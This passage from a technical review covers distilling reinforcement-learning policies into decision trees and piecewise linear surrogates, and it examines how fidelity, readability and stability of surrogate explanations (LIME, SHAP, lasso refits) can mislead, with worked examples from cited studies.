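*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang et al., 2022) describes two extensions of VIPER. The simpler one, IVIPER, fits each agent's tree separately and assumes that the other agents play like their neural teachers. MAVIPER fits the trees together, adding one level to each in turn. It calculates how much an agent would lose by taking its worst action, averaged over the actions the other agents might take. Before each new split, it predicts what the other agents' finished trees would do in every training state and discards the states in which too few of them would act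 correctly.

With trees of depth 4, MAVIPER's defenders succeeded in about 77% of rounds, averaged over a range of opponents. IVIPER's defenders succeeded in 33%, and trees fitted by plain imitation in 24%. The two MAVIPER defenders tended to base their decisions on different targets, while both IVIPER defenders concentrated on the same one. Removing either the new weight or the prediction step lowered performance. MAVIPER's advantage was smaller in other games, and in this game a tree fitted by plain imitation worked just as well for the adversary.

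MAVIPER discards states, which partly addresses the problem that Vos and Verwer found. It uses the trees' limited capacity on situations that the team of trees can handle, rather than on every situation that the teachers can handle. This may matter less with much larger trees. Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees, fitted with ordinary CART to 100,000 unweighted examples, had about 1,800 internal nodes each, whereas the largest trees that Milani and colleagues allowed, at depth 6, have at most 63.

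### Choosing states in recent work

Expert knowledge can replace the teacher's values as the basis for choosing training states. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a neural network to reroute electricity in a simulated grid, then distilled it into a tree with 100 leaves. They kept only states where at least one power line exceeded 85% of its capacity, because the choice of action matters most when the grid is under stress.

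The tree chose the teacher's most likely action in 78.3% of test states, but it earned a higher average reward than the teacher (5,584 versus 4,530). It kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the teacher. The researchers suggest that the selected states helped. They also point out that the teacher was only partly trained and sampled its actions from its probabilities, while the tree always made the same choice in a given state. They did not test a tree trained on all states or a teacher that always takes its most likely action, so their results don't separate these effects.

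A rule based on line loading was probably sensible here, because the teacher's value estimates explained only about 15% of the variation in returns. Weights calculated from those estimates could easily have emphasized the wrong states. But the 85% loading threshold is fixed, and Dmitruka and Freivalds note that a different one could change the balance between early intervention and unnecessary switching. The tree also briefly loaded one line above 120% of its capacity in an episode it completed, so the high average reward did not rule out unsafe moments.

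*The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) applies a more precise criterion to a service that runs language models and has to decide when to lower the quality of its answers. Its objective for fitting a tree is

Σ μ(s) [Q(s, tree's action) − Q(s, best action)],

where Q is a cost, so lower is better, and μ(s) is how often the system is in state s. A state therefore matters if it is common, if the tree's mistake there is expensive, or both. This requires a solved model of the system. The frequencies also come from the optimal policy, so they may be wrong for a tree that behaves differently.

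Researchers also disagree on what makes a state critical. *Drowning in Routine* (2026), which is about training agents, not distilling them, calls a state routine if the return has the same distribution whichever of its possible actions the policy takes, and critical otherwise. A 40-step episode with two critical states has a "decision density" of 5%.

This definition covers only actions the policy might take. A teacher that always turns before a bend has only one such action there, so the state counts as routine, even though a surrogate that fails to turn will crash. VIPER's weight also includes actions the teacher would never take, which makes it better suited to choosing a surrogate's training states.

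### Learned values and learned selectors

VIPER and *LIMIS* both use reinforcement learning to weight examples, but for different purposes. VIPER uses the Q-values its teacher already learned while training to drive or play, so distillation needs no further reinforcement learning. *LIMIS* trains a separate selector, with fidelity as the reward.

VIPER's weights therefore take much less computation, and they can be explained, because a state has a high weight when a mistake there loses a lot of reward. However, a state has the same weight whether the surrogate tree has three nodes or three thousand. The *LIMIS* selector can learn to leave out an important example that a linear formula cannot fit along with the others. VIPER gets some feedback from its surrogates through the states they visit and the final choice among trees, but it does not adjust the weights to what a tree can represent,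 and it lacked that information on frozen lake.

### Inventing a handful of examples

The training states can also be invented rather than chosen from recorded ones. In *Behaviour Distillation*, Lupu, Lu and colleagues (2024) created sets of state-action pairs so small that two pairs were enough to train a cart-pole policy and four to train a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Their algorithm, HaDES, uses no teacher. It makes many slightly altered copies of the current set, trains a neural network on each, and measures each network's return. It then shifts the examples in the directions that gave higher returns.

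This is another two-level problem, and like REINFORCE, HaDES does not need the derivative of the reward. It also takes a lot of computation. The main experiments on robot control used 64 pairs, 2,048 altered copies per round and 2,000 rounds, so producing each set required training about four million networks.

The students were networks with layers of 512 units, so they had at least thousands of weights, too many for four examples to determine. The rest depDepends on the network's starting weights and its training procedure, and HaDES adjusts the examples until all three together produce good behaviour. When Lupu and colleagues used the same initial weights every time, they got higher returns, but the examples worked less well for training other networks. Examples developed with varying initial weights transferred much better to networks of other sizes.

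For a large student, a few examples therefore serve as a compressed training set. They save training data, but the student has the capacity to fit a larger set, and using fewer examples doesn't make its policy easier to read. For a small student, examples are left out so that it doesn't have to match patterns it cannot represent together. A set that serves one purpose may not serve the other. An ordinary regression tree fitted to the four Hopper pairs could produce at most four different actions, while a neural network fitted to them varies its action smoothly between and beyond them.

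A person can still learn from the invented examples. The two cart-pole pairs amount to a rule to push left if the pole leans left, and otherwise to push right. Lupu and colleagues recommend treating such interpretations as hypotheses and testing them by changing the examples and observing how the trained policy changes.

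## How many simple pieces does it take to reproduce a policy?

A policy can be simple in most states and complicated in a few. A driving policy might steer in proportion to the car's distance from the centre of the lane on every straight road, but behave quite differently at a junction. A single model complex enough for the junction would be needlessly hard to read on the straight road, so some methods give each region of states its own formula. A person can only read the result if there are few regions, so the number of regions matters as well as the return.

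### Regions around stored points

Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025), in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, divide the states with a Voronoi partition. Their surrogate is a list of stored states, each with a linear formula attached. To choose an action in a new state s, one finds the nearest stored state and applies its formula. The region of a stored state c_i therefore contains every s for which

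‖s − c_i‖ ≤ ‖s − c_j‖ for every other stored state c_j.

The method starts with a single region. In each round, the teacher plays one episode and the program fits each formula to the teacher's actions in that formula's region. Every 20 or 50 rounds, depending on the task, the program checks whether to split any regions. It goes through the teacher's latest episode and, at each state, computes the average squared difference between the teacher's action and the formula's since the episode entered the current region. If this average passes a threshold at a state far enough from the region's stored state, the program adds the new state to its list with a new formula. Every 100 rounds, it also merges neighbouring regions whose formulas have nearly the same coefficients.

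The researchers overfit each formula on purpose. They want it to match its own region closely, and if new data doesn't fit, they would rather add a region than accept a looser fit. This is risky because every possible state belongs to some region, including states the teacher never visited. If the surrogate drifts into one of those, it applies a formula fitted to examples from other states.

The researchers tested the method on two small tasks. In the first, an agent crosses a square to reach a corner while avoiding a pit in the middle. They distilled the same teacher 85 times, and their best surrogate had 13 regions. The median return was 15.4, compared with 17.0 for the teacher, but the averages were further apart, at 12.7 and 16.6. About 13% of the surrogates' episodes were low outliers with an average return of −8, and the researchers saw that the agent sometimes failed to avoid the pit.

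The other task is mountain car, in which a car is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The state is the car's position x and velocity v, and the action is a force between −1 (full power left) and 1 (full power right). The surrogates' average return was 93.53, practically the same as the teacher's 93.48. The best surrogate had 32 regions.

That is more than the policy seems to need. If one enters each of the 32 stored states into its own published formula, 23 of the formulas give a force within 0.02 of full power in one direction or the other. For example, these two formulas belong to neighbouring regions:

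- −0.801x + 0.917v + 0.412, stored at x = −0.701 and v = 0.030
- −0.350x − 0.090v + 0.774, stored at x = −0.651 and v = 0.033

Both formulas give a force of 1.00 at their stored states, and they differ by only 0.03 halfway between them. The program did not merge them because its merging rule compares coefficients, and their velocity weights differ by about 1. But the velocity never exceeds 0.07, so this difference can change the force by at most 0.07. A rule that compared the formulas' outputs could have merged them.

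The splitting threshold also tends to produce many regions. For mountain car it is a mean squared error of 0.00001, or a typical error in the force of about 0.003. Few formulas will be that accurate over a wide region, so the number of regions depends heavily on the minimum distance between a new stored state and the old one.

### Using the teacher's critic to place regions

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) replaces the splitting rule with one that uses the teacher's critic to decide where to add regions. The teachers are trained with TD3, an algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate the action value Q(s,a). The method therefore needs access to the critic as well as the teacher's actions.

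It first records 100 of the teacher's episodes and then repeats these steps:

1. Fit each region's formula to the teacher's actions there.
2. In each region, list the states that lie beyond a minimum distance from the stored state.
3. Use the critic to estimate the value of the formula's action in each listed state, and keep the 50% to 80% with the lowest values.
4. Group the remaining states into clusters, and store the centre of each cluster as the start of a new region.

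This time the researchers didn't expect overfitting to be a problem, because the formulas are linear. They compared the method with a variant that places new regions at random, running each 20 times per task:

| Task | Teacher's return | Return, critic | Return, random | Pieces, critic | Pieces, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square with a pit | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Mountain car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
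| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

In LunarLander, a spacecraft has to land softly between two flags. The critic-driven surrogates needed about 56 pieces, compared with 152 for random placement, and their return was 6 points lower. Returns varied so much between runs that this gap could be chance. BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, provides the best evidence for the critic, because the critic-driven surrogates had a higher return than random placement with a third of the pieces. They still lost more than a quarter of the teacher's return, and their average of 226 is below 250, the score at which *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* counts the task as solved.

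The number of pieces understates how much there is to read. In LunarLander, a state has eight features and an action has two parts, so each piece consists of a stored state of eight numbers and two formulas with nine numbers each. The 56 pieces contain about 1,450 numbers in total. BipedalWalker has 24 features and four-part actions, so its 117 pieces contain about 14,500 numbers.

### A mountain car in three formulas

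With a larger minimum distance, one run on mountain car produced only three pieces:

| Region | Stored state (x, v) | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Left slope | (−0.880, 0.002) | −8.972x + 30.034v − 6.660 |
| Valley | (−0.573, 0.000) | −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567 |
| Right slope | (−0.175, 0.044) | 1.000 |

(The paper prints the last position as −175, presumably a misprint for −0.175.)

The car starts at rest in the valley. At x = −0.573 and v = 0, the valley formula gives

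1.058 + 0 − 1.567 = −0.51,

so the car backs up to the left. On the left slope, a different formula takes over. While the car is still climbing quickly, at x = −0.75 and v = −0.03, the force is −0.83 and continues to push it uphill. Once the car has slowed to a stop at x = −0.88, the formula gives about 1.2, which the environment limits to 1, and the car accelerates back down.

It then returns to the valley with a positive velocity. At x = −0.573 and v = 0.03, the valley formula gives

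1.058 + 1.198 − 1.567 = 0.69.

The same formula that made the car back up now drives it forward. At this position the force changes sign at v = 0.013, so the formula pushes the car right if it is already moving right faster than that, and left otherwise. On the right slope, the car uses full power until it reaches the top.

With only 13 numbers, counting the stored states, this is about as readable as a distilled policy gets, and a person can work through a whole drive by hand. The borders between regions are also easy to describe. Positions range over 1.8 units and velocities over only 0.14, so the nearest stored state depends almost entirely on position, and the regions are three vertical strips in a plot of velocity against position.

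Deproost and colleagues show a successful drive with these formulas but don't report an average return for them. The surrogates with about six pieces had an average return of 90.8. Reaching the goal adds 100 to the return, and each step subtracts 0.1 times the squared force. If every drive succeeded, the surrogates lost an average of 9.2 to the force penalty, nearly 50% more than the teacher's 6.3.

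### Does a low value mean a bad formula?

The critic-driven method adds regions where the formula's action has a low value, but a low value can have two causes. The formula may have chosen badly, or the state may be bad whatever the action. Suppose that the critic gives these estimates for a lander:

| State | Value of teacher's action | Value of surrogate's action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
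| Tumbling just above the ground | −95 | −96 | 1 |
| Descending normally | 180 | 140 | 40 |

The rule ranks the tumbling state as the one most in need of a new region, although a perfect copy of the teacher would gain only 1 there. The surrogate's real mistake is in the normal descent. The difference

Q(s, teacher's action) − Q(s, surrogate's action)

would single it out, and calculating it requires only one more query to the critic per state. Li and colleagues already used this difference to choose the splits in their policy trees. It also cancels any error the critic makes equally for both actions.

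Discounting makes this worse. In mountain car, nearly all the reward comes at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, the goal's 100 points are worth about 90 from 10 steps away and about 37 from 100 steps away. The rule would therefore tend to add regions for the early part of the drive even if the surrogate copied the teacher perfectly.

The rule also has no absolute standard. Some states always have the lowest values in their region, so the rule can keep splitting a region whose formula is already perfect, as long as some states lie beyond the minimum distance. In the square with a pit, reducing that distance from 0.6 to 0.3 raised the number of regions from three to nine. The final count depends largely on a setting chosen by hand, so it isn't a reliable measure of how complicated the policy is. With the difference rule, the method could stop once no state lost more than a chosen amount.

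The 2026 experiments compared the critic only with random placement, so they can't show whether the critic works better than the 2025 rule, which used imitation error, or whether the difference in values would work better than either.

### Trees with many leaves

A Voronoi border is hard to put into words. The border between stored states c₁ and c₂ is the set of states where

2(c₂ − c₁)·s = ‖c₂‖² − ‖c₁‖²,

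which in LunarLander usually involves all eight features. Deproost and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty in 2025 and suggested that a later version should divide the states along single features, as decision trees do. The linear model U-tree, which Guiliang Liu and colleagues had developed earlier, combines both ideas. It splits on one feature at a time and has a linear formula in each leaf, so a reader can describe a region with conditions such as "height below 0.2 and falling faster than 0.1".

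Ordinary trees have a fixed action in each leaf, so they may need far more leaves. In the drone study by Farooq and Iqbal, agreement rose with maximum tree depth, from 91.2% at depth 10 to 95.4% at depth 12 and 97.9% at depth 15. Increasing the depth to 20 enlarged each tree from about 1,800 internal nodes to about 4,200 but raised agreement by only 0.4 percentage points.

Better features helped much more than extra depth. Depth-15 trees using the 14 raw observations reached only 78.2% agreement. The rest of the improvement came from 50 constructed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. A tree can test a distance in one split but needs many splits to approximate it from coordinates.

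Farooq and Iqbal use their full trees for computer verification, not for reading. They converted them into a probabilistic model and used a program called PRISM to check 18 properties, such as a collision probability of at most 1%. With five drones this took 52 minutes, and 16 of the properties held. The trees' high agreement guarantees almost nothing about the original networks, since the worst-case bound adds the 2.1% disagreement rate once for each of the 200 steps:

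0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.2,

which is useless as an upper limit on a probability.

Simulations of the networks gave more useful evidence. Their safety figures closely matched the tree model's, but the probability of capturing every target was 48.2% in the simulations and 43.8% in the tree model. Where the trees and networks disagreed may explain the difference. About 68% of the disagreements occurred where at least three other drones were within communication range, and only 7% where a collision was close.

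Researchers can also grow a large tree and then cut it back. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, started with trees of up to 1,024 leaves, which was enough for some tasks but not others. The tree for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, scored 355, the same as its teacher, while the tree for half-cheetah scored 5,023, compared with 8,898 for its teacher.

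The best of the three pruning methods counts how often the policy visits each node, removes a batch of the least-visited ones, and runs the policy again. If the return falls too far, it restores the batch and tries removing half as many. This check is necessary because a rarely visited node may handle a critical state. On CartPole, pruning reduced the tree to six leaves without lowering performance.

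In the version of LunarLander with continuous actions, the return did not fall steadily as the tree shrank:

| Leaves | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The 32-leaf tree did much better than the 116-leaf tree it came from. Some of this may be luck, since returns varied widely between episodes and the best of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. But a tree's size is a poor guide to its return. On LunarLander, the 32-leaf tree even scored higher than the 56 linear pieces (206 versus 155), but the tree's teacher was much better too (262 versus 162), so these scores don't fairly compare the two kinds of surrogate.

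### High agreement, poor control

A surrogate can follow its teacher closely, earn the full return, and still be a worse controller. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a Master's seminar project, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) distilled a network that balances a pole on a moving cart into a tree of depth 7. They added noise to the teacher's actions while recording examples, so that the data would include recoveries from near-falls. They also gave the tree a feature that combines the pole's angle with its angular velocity:

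urgency = θ + Kω,

where K is a constant. A single split on urgency separates a pole that is falling from one that is leaning but already swinging back.

The tree's forces closely tracked the teacher's, and it kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes. But the tree can only output a limited number of fixed forces. The teacher made fine adjustments and held the pole almost still, while the tree rapidly switched the force from one direction to the other and the pole kept swinging between two angles. The reward is 1 for every step in which the pole stays up, so the return does not register the difference. In a real machine, such switching would wear out the motor. (The paper puts the swings at about ±0.5 radians, but its failure limit is ±0.209, so one of these figures must be wrong.)

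Linear pieces avoid this inside a region because the force changes smoothly there, but the force can still jump at the border between regions. When the car controlled by three linear pieces enters the right slope at x = −0.312 with a velocity of 0.04, the force rises from 0.61 to 1 in one step.

Agreement and return can also conflict directly. SILVER, a method that Peilang Li, Umer Siddique and Yongcan Cao introduced in 2025, fits a surrogate to a few states where the policy seems undecided. To find them, it calculates Shapley values for each state, which divide the credit for the chosen action among the features. It then sorts these sets of values into one cluster per action and finds a state midway between each pair of clusters. The original method inferred the action in each midway state from the clusters, but this inference becomes unreliable with more than two actions.

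Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, query the teacher for its action instead. They tested this on the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man, whose 9 actions give 36 pairs of clusters, and Road Runner, whose 18 actions give 153. They fitted each Ms. Pac-Man surrogate to only 36 examples and each Road Runner surrogate to only 153. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression (which scores each action with a linear formula and picks the highest) agreed with its teacher in 82.9% of states but had a low return. In Road Runner, a tree agreed with its teacher in only 54.7% of states but had a higher return than the teacher.

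A few months later, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, gave up selecting examples. They still calculate Shapley values to show which features matter, but they fit the surrogate to every state in 1,000 of the teacher's episodes. They compared trees, logistic regression and linear regression on teachers trained with different algorithms. These are the surrogates' returns as a percentage of the teacher's:

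| Task and teacher | Tree | Logistic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

Linear regression fails because it predicts the action's number and rounds it. In this version of LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine. If the teacher fires only the left and right engines in similar states, and does so equally often, the regression predicts 2 and fires the main engine.

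In the last row of the table, the tree agreed with the teacher in 78.0% of states and logistic regression in 73.0%, yet the tree earned less than a quarter as much return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That is sensible for a surrogate that will replace its teacher, but if the surrogate is meant to explain the teacher, a return of 198.4% is a sign that it behaves differently. High agreement can also be trivial. A third teacher, trained with A2C, chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states of Ms. Pac-Man, so a single-leaf tree copied it perfectly.

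The two papers directly compare SILVER and ReShap only on CartPole with linear surrogates, where the methods performed about equally well. The papers therefore don't establish whether using a few selected states is better or worse than using all of them.

### At what size does a surrogate stop being readable?

The answer depends on whether a person wants to follow one decision or understand the whole policy. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* measures the two separately, without human readers. The researchers rewrote each policy as a plain list of calculations, then used the time the program took to choose an action as a proxy for the first and its size in bytes as a proxy for the second. Trees were more readable than small neural networks by running time, but a network could be more readable by size than a tree with a similar number of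 parameters. The two measures can disagree because a tree uses only one of its branches for any given decision.

The two measures differ widely for the drone trees. One decision takes at most 15 comparisons, which a person can follow in a minute or so, but nobody could keep all 1,800 nodes in mind. The 56-piece lander surrogate is difficult by both measures. To choose one action by hand, a person would have to compare the state with up to 56 stored states across eight features and then apply the formulas.

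To be understandable, a small tree also needs features that people can interpret. In *ReShap*, one path through the LunarLander tree leads to firing the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 0.1 and its rotation speed is at most 0.02. A pilot could question that rule. In the Atari games, the features are 16 numbers that a neural network, itself a black box, computes from the screen. The first split for Ms. Pac-Man depends on whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, which a player can't relate to ghosts or pellets.

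Qian and Zhao tested readability on 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, and Qian and colleagues tested it on 50 people. In both studies, participants saw a Ms. Pac-Man tree and the feature values for four states. They had to work out the tree's action in each state, then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. This tests whether people can follow a tree, but not whether the tree helps them predict the network or notice its mistakes. Neither study varied the tree's size, so they can't show how large a tree can get before people can no longer follow it.

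*ReShap*, the later study, has two further problems. It prints its trees only to depth three to keep them legible, but the returns it reports are for the full, larger trees. The four questions also seem to belong to a different tree. They give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, which match the splits in Qian and Zhao's earlier tree, whereas the *ReShap* example uses features 7, 11 and 13 with thresholds between 0.81 and 20.08.

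Ringer and Tokic measure readability by the number of leaves, but they point out that a larger tree with familiar features may be easier to understand than a smaller one without them. They also call for user studies to test the measure. Until someone runs a study with trees of several sizes, any limit on readable size is a guess, though three formulas in two variables are clearly readable, unlike a tree with 1,800 nodes. Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting only the parts of a tree that lead to possible collisions, which have 8 to 15 nodes each, and leaving the rest to the verification program.

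## Does high fidelity make an explanation correct and stable?

A surrogate can be small enough to read, match the black box almost perfectly, and still give the wrong reasons for the black box's outputs. Fidelity scores compare only outputs, and very different formulas can produce the same outputs.

### Different weights, same outputs

The simplest case has two identical features. Suppose a table records each person's height in centimetres and again in inches, and someone has rescaled both columns so that x₁ = x₂ for everyone. If the black box computes 3x₁ and ignores x₂, it is matched exactly by every formula

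g(x) = ax₁ + bx₂ with a + b = 3.

The weights could be (3, 0), (0, 3) or even (10, −7). All of these fit the examples equally well, so the result depends on the fitting method. Ridge regression with a small penalty returns about (1.5, 1.5), because an even split has the smallest sum of squares. The lasso penalises (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) equally, so its answer can depend on the order in which the software processes the columns.

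Strongly correlated features cause nearly the same problem. Suppose the black box is 3x₁, x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The surrogate 3x₂ puts all its weight on a feature that the black box ignores. Its mean squared error is 9 × 2 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.18, and the black box's output has a variance of 9, so the surrogate has an R² of 0.98.

To tell the two features apart, you have to query the black box on inputs where x₁ changes and x₂ doesn't. LIME does this by varying the features independently, but that produces impossible inputs, such as a person who is both 180 centimetres and 60 inches tall. SILO, MAPLE and LIMIS fit their surrogates to real examples, which contain little information about how the black box treats such inputs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) cites earlier work that describes this as a choice between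 being true to the model and being true to the data.

Burger used census data to measure how correlations between features affect surrogate explanations. He trained a random forest on six features from the Adult dataset and explained its predictions for 250 people. Each surrogate was a ridge regression fitted to 1,500 examples drawn from the 150 real people most similar to the person being explained. He then shuffled each column of those examples separately, which kept each feature's values but destroyed the correlations between features. The feature with the largest weight changed for 20.4% of people, while the surrogates' mean squared error on real neighbours rose only from 0.0064 to 0.0066. Some of the changes in top feature were ordinary sampling variation, since redrawing the examples without shuffling changed it for 8.0% of people.

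Burger points out that neither set of weights is necessarily wrong. If the black box responds nonlinearly to a feature, or its features interact, two linear formulas can describe different aspects of it.

*Regional Explanations* finds that LIME and local Shapley values can credit the wrong features even when the features are independent and the computation is exact. In Syn1, for example, LIME gives weight to X₃ and X₄ at query points where the black box ignores them. This mistake also lowers fidelity, so a good fidelity score would rule it out, but a surrogate that confuses two correlated features can still score very well.

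### Looking at every good formula

One response is to report what all the good formulas have in common. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines the set of near-optimal models as every model whose loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. It measures each model's reliance on a feature by how much scrambling that feature's values raises the loss. The feature's "model class reliance" is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the set.

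A range for each weight shows which weights a reader can rely on. Suppose the black box computes 3x₁ + 2x₃, where x₃ is unrelated to the other features, and we accept any formula with a mean squared error of up to 0.18. The weight on x₁ can then be anywhere from about 0 to 6, because x₂ can make up the difference, while the weight on x₃ has to stay between about 1.6 and 2.4. A reader can rely on the weight for x₃ but can't conclude from these examples that x₁ matters at all.

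Tohidian and colleagues calculate model class reliance, the range of importance a feature can have across near-optimal formulas, within a neighbourhood of the query point. They prove that their method for finding a suitable neighbourhood is consistent, meaning that it becomes reliable as data grows. The approach addresses two causes of wrong weights: the neighbourhood search is meant to exclude examples that follow a different pattern, and the range reveals features that can substitute for each other. It still can't identify which near-optimal formula resembles the black box's own calculation.

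*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) gives an example with 1,000 near-optimal logistic regressions fitted to artificial data with 1,000 correlated features. Feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600, and the two had similar importance scores, so they were probably almost interchangeable. Someone who looked at only one model could easily have concluded that one of these features mattered and the other didn't.

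### Explaining the same input twice

When several formulas fit equally well, small chance differences can decide which one the user sees. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* distinguishes two tests for this. Stability compares repeated explanations of the same input, and regularity compares explanations of real inputs that are close together.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed an early measure for nearby inputs:

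L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where E(x) is the list of weights in the explanation of x, and x′ ranges over inputs within a small distance of x. In a test with two features, LIME and SHAP gave steady explanations of a linear classifier but often inconsistent ones for neighbouring inputs to a neural network. The researchers also altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that the classifier's probability for "bull mastiff" went from 0.7308 to 0.7307. A gradient-based explanation of the prediction changed dramatically.

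A correct explanation can have a large L, because the black box itself may change abruptly. For example, two inputs to Syn1 might differ only in X₁₀, which is −0.01 in one and 0.01 in the other. The correct weights are √10 apart and the inputs are 0.02 apart, so a perfect explanation has an L of at least 158. The global fit has an L of zero and is wrong on both sides of X₁₀ = 0. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that someone debugging a model may want to see its erratic behaviour. But if the goal is to understand the phenomenon the model predicts, they think the explanation should include only features the model uses consistently in the neighbourhood.

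Repeating the explanation of a single input is a cleaner test, because any difference must come from the explanation method. *ITL-LIME* (2025) compared the features each method selected in repeated runs, dividing the number of shared features by the number selected in either run. LIME scored 79% in one setting and 87% in another. The paper's proposed method, which uses real examples instead of LIME's random perturbations, scored 100% throughout.

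A method with no random steps always scores 100% on this test, even if its explanations are wrong. This applies to BELLA, which Radulovic and colleagues designed to be deterministic, and to *LIMIS* once its selector is trained. But training the selector involves random draws, so a second selector trained on the same data could produce a different formula for the same person.

Patel explained a random forest's predictions for 120 people from the Adult data, running LIME five times and KernelSHAP three times for each person. The median rank correlation between the feature rankings from two runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP. The top three features usually stayed the same.

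Patel then rounded each person's age to the midpoint of one of three equally wide bins before the forest received it. This typically changed LIME's weight for age 3.2 times as much as rerunning LIME did, but the median R² of the surrogates only went from 0.545 to 0.544. Measuring fidelity therefore would not have revealed that the explanations had changed. An R² of 0.545 is low, though, so this is weak evidence about surrogates with high fidelity. With ten bins, the change in the weight was only 6% of the variation between runs. Patel recommends measuring that variation before attributing a change in an explanation to anything else, which only requires running the method again.

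### Refitting with random noise

Craig and colleagues include a stability check in local distillation, which fits a separate lasso formula at each query point. A lasso either keeps a feature or drops it, so a tiny change in the data can reverse the decision for a feature near the threshold. Their check works as follows:

1. Add a random number from a normal distribution to each training outcome, and another to the teacher's prediction at the query point.
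2. Refit the formula with the same example weights and the same penalty.
3. Repeat this 100 times with new random numbers.
4. Report the share of refits in which each feature has a nonzero weight.

The amount of noise depends on a setting t. Scaled by the example weights, the noise has a variance of

τ² = tσ²/n_eff,

where σ² is the variance of the teacher's errors on held-out data and n_eff is the effective sample size. For a training example with a weight of 1/n_eff, this amounts to adding noise with a standard deviation of √t × σ to its outcome. If t is 1, the noise is as large as the teacher's typical error. Craig and colleagues use the largest t that keeps the median prediction error within 5% of its value without noise.

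For one car with average fuel economy, the lasso kept seven of the eight features:

| Feature | Weight | Share of refits that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the car | −5.11 | 100% |
| Model year | 2.28 | 100% |
| Made in Europe | 0.40 | 99% |
| Acceleration | 0.52 | 99% |
| Made in Japan | 0.41 | 98% |
| Cylinders | 0.24 | 75% |
| Horsepower | −0.17 | 70% |

The number of cylinders has a small positive weight, as if extra cylinders saved fuel. Cars with more cylinders are usually heavier, and the formula already subtracts a lot for weight, so the positive term may just be a correction. A reader who saw only the formula might believe that extra cylinders save fuel. The 75% is a warning that the feature might not belong in the formula.

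Craig and colleagues tested the check on simulated data in which only three features mattered. Before filtering, each formula contained 7 to 12 irrelevant features on average, depending on the setting. Keeping only the features that appeared in more than 90% of refits reduced that average to below 2.5 and retained 86% to 95% of the relevant features.

The check can't detect an error that affects every refit in the same way. In Syn1, local distillation gives half the total weight to examples from the wrong side of the boundary. Every refit uses those same weights, so X₃ and X₄ would probably appear in most refits even though they are irrelevant at the query point.

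The researchers deliberately keep the weights fixed. Refitting on random subsets of the data, the usual alternative, would mean recomputing the teacher's predictions each time. It could also change which examples count as similar, and they want to separate that from uncertainty about the features. But a user who sees a selection rate of 100% may not realise that the test never varied the choice of examples, which changed the top feature for many people in Burger's experiment.

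### What the stability theorem guarantees

Craig and colleagues prove a limit on how much a single training outcome can affect these selection rates. If one outcome changes by Δ, the probability of selecting a given feature changes by at most

√(2/π) × (C/τ) × (1/√n_eff + L/n_eff^(1/4)) × |Δ|.

C is a constant that depends on the data. L is the most the teacher's prediction at the query point can change per unit change in one training outcome. L is zero for a teacher that never uses the training data, but TabPFN takes that data as input before making a prediction.

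Without noise, a feature is either in the formula or out of it, and a tiny change can add or remove it. Averaging over random noise makes this transition gradual, and more noise (a larger τ) makes it more gradual. A larger effective sample size also improves stability because each outcome has less influence on the fit.

Smaller neighbourhoods therefore weaken the guarantee when τ is fixed. If L is also zero, reducing the effective sample size from 200 to 50 doubles the limit. In practice, the rule for choosing τ adds more noise when examples are scarce, and substituting that rule into the formula removes n_eff from the first term. The guarantee then holds up in a small neighbourhood only because the refits are noisier, which makes them less informative about which features matter.

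The proof also treats the example weights as fixed, but they come from the teacher's predictions. If the teacher learned from the training data, changing one outcome could therefore change all the weights. L accounts for the effect on the teacher's prediction at the query point but not the effect on the weights. The proof also assumes that, among the examples with substantial weight, no feature in the formula is nearly a combination of the others. This excludes near-duplicate features, for which stability is most in doubt.

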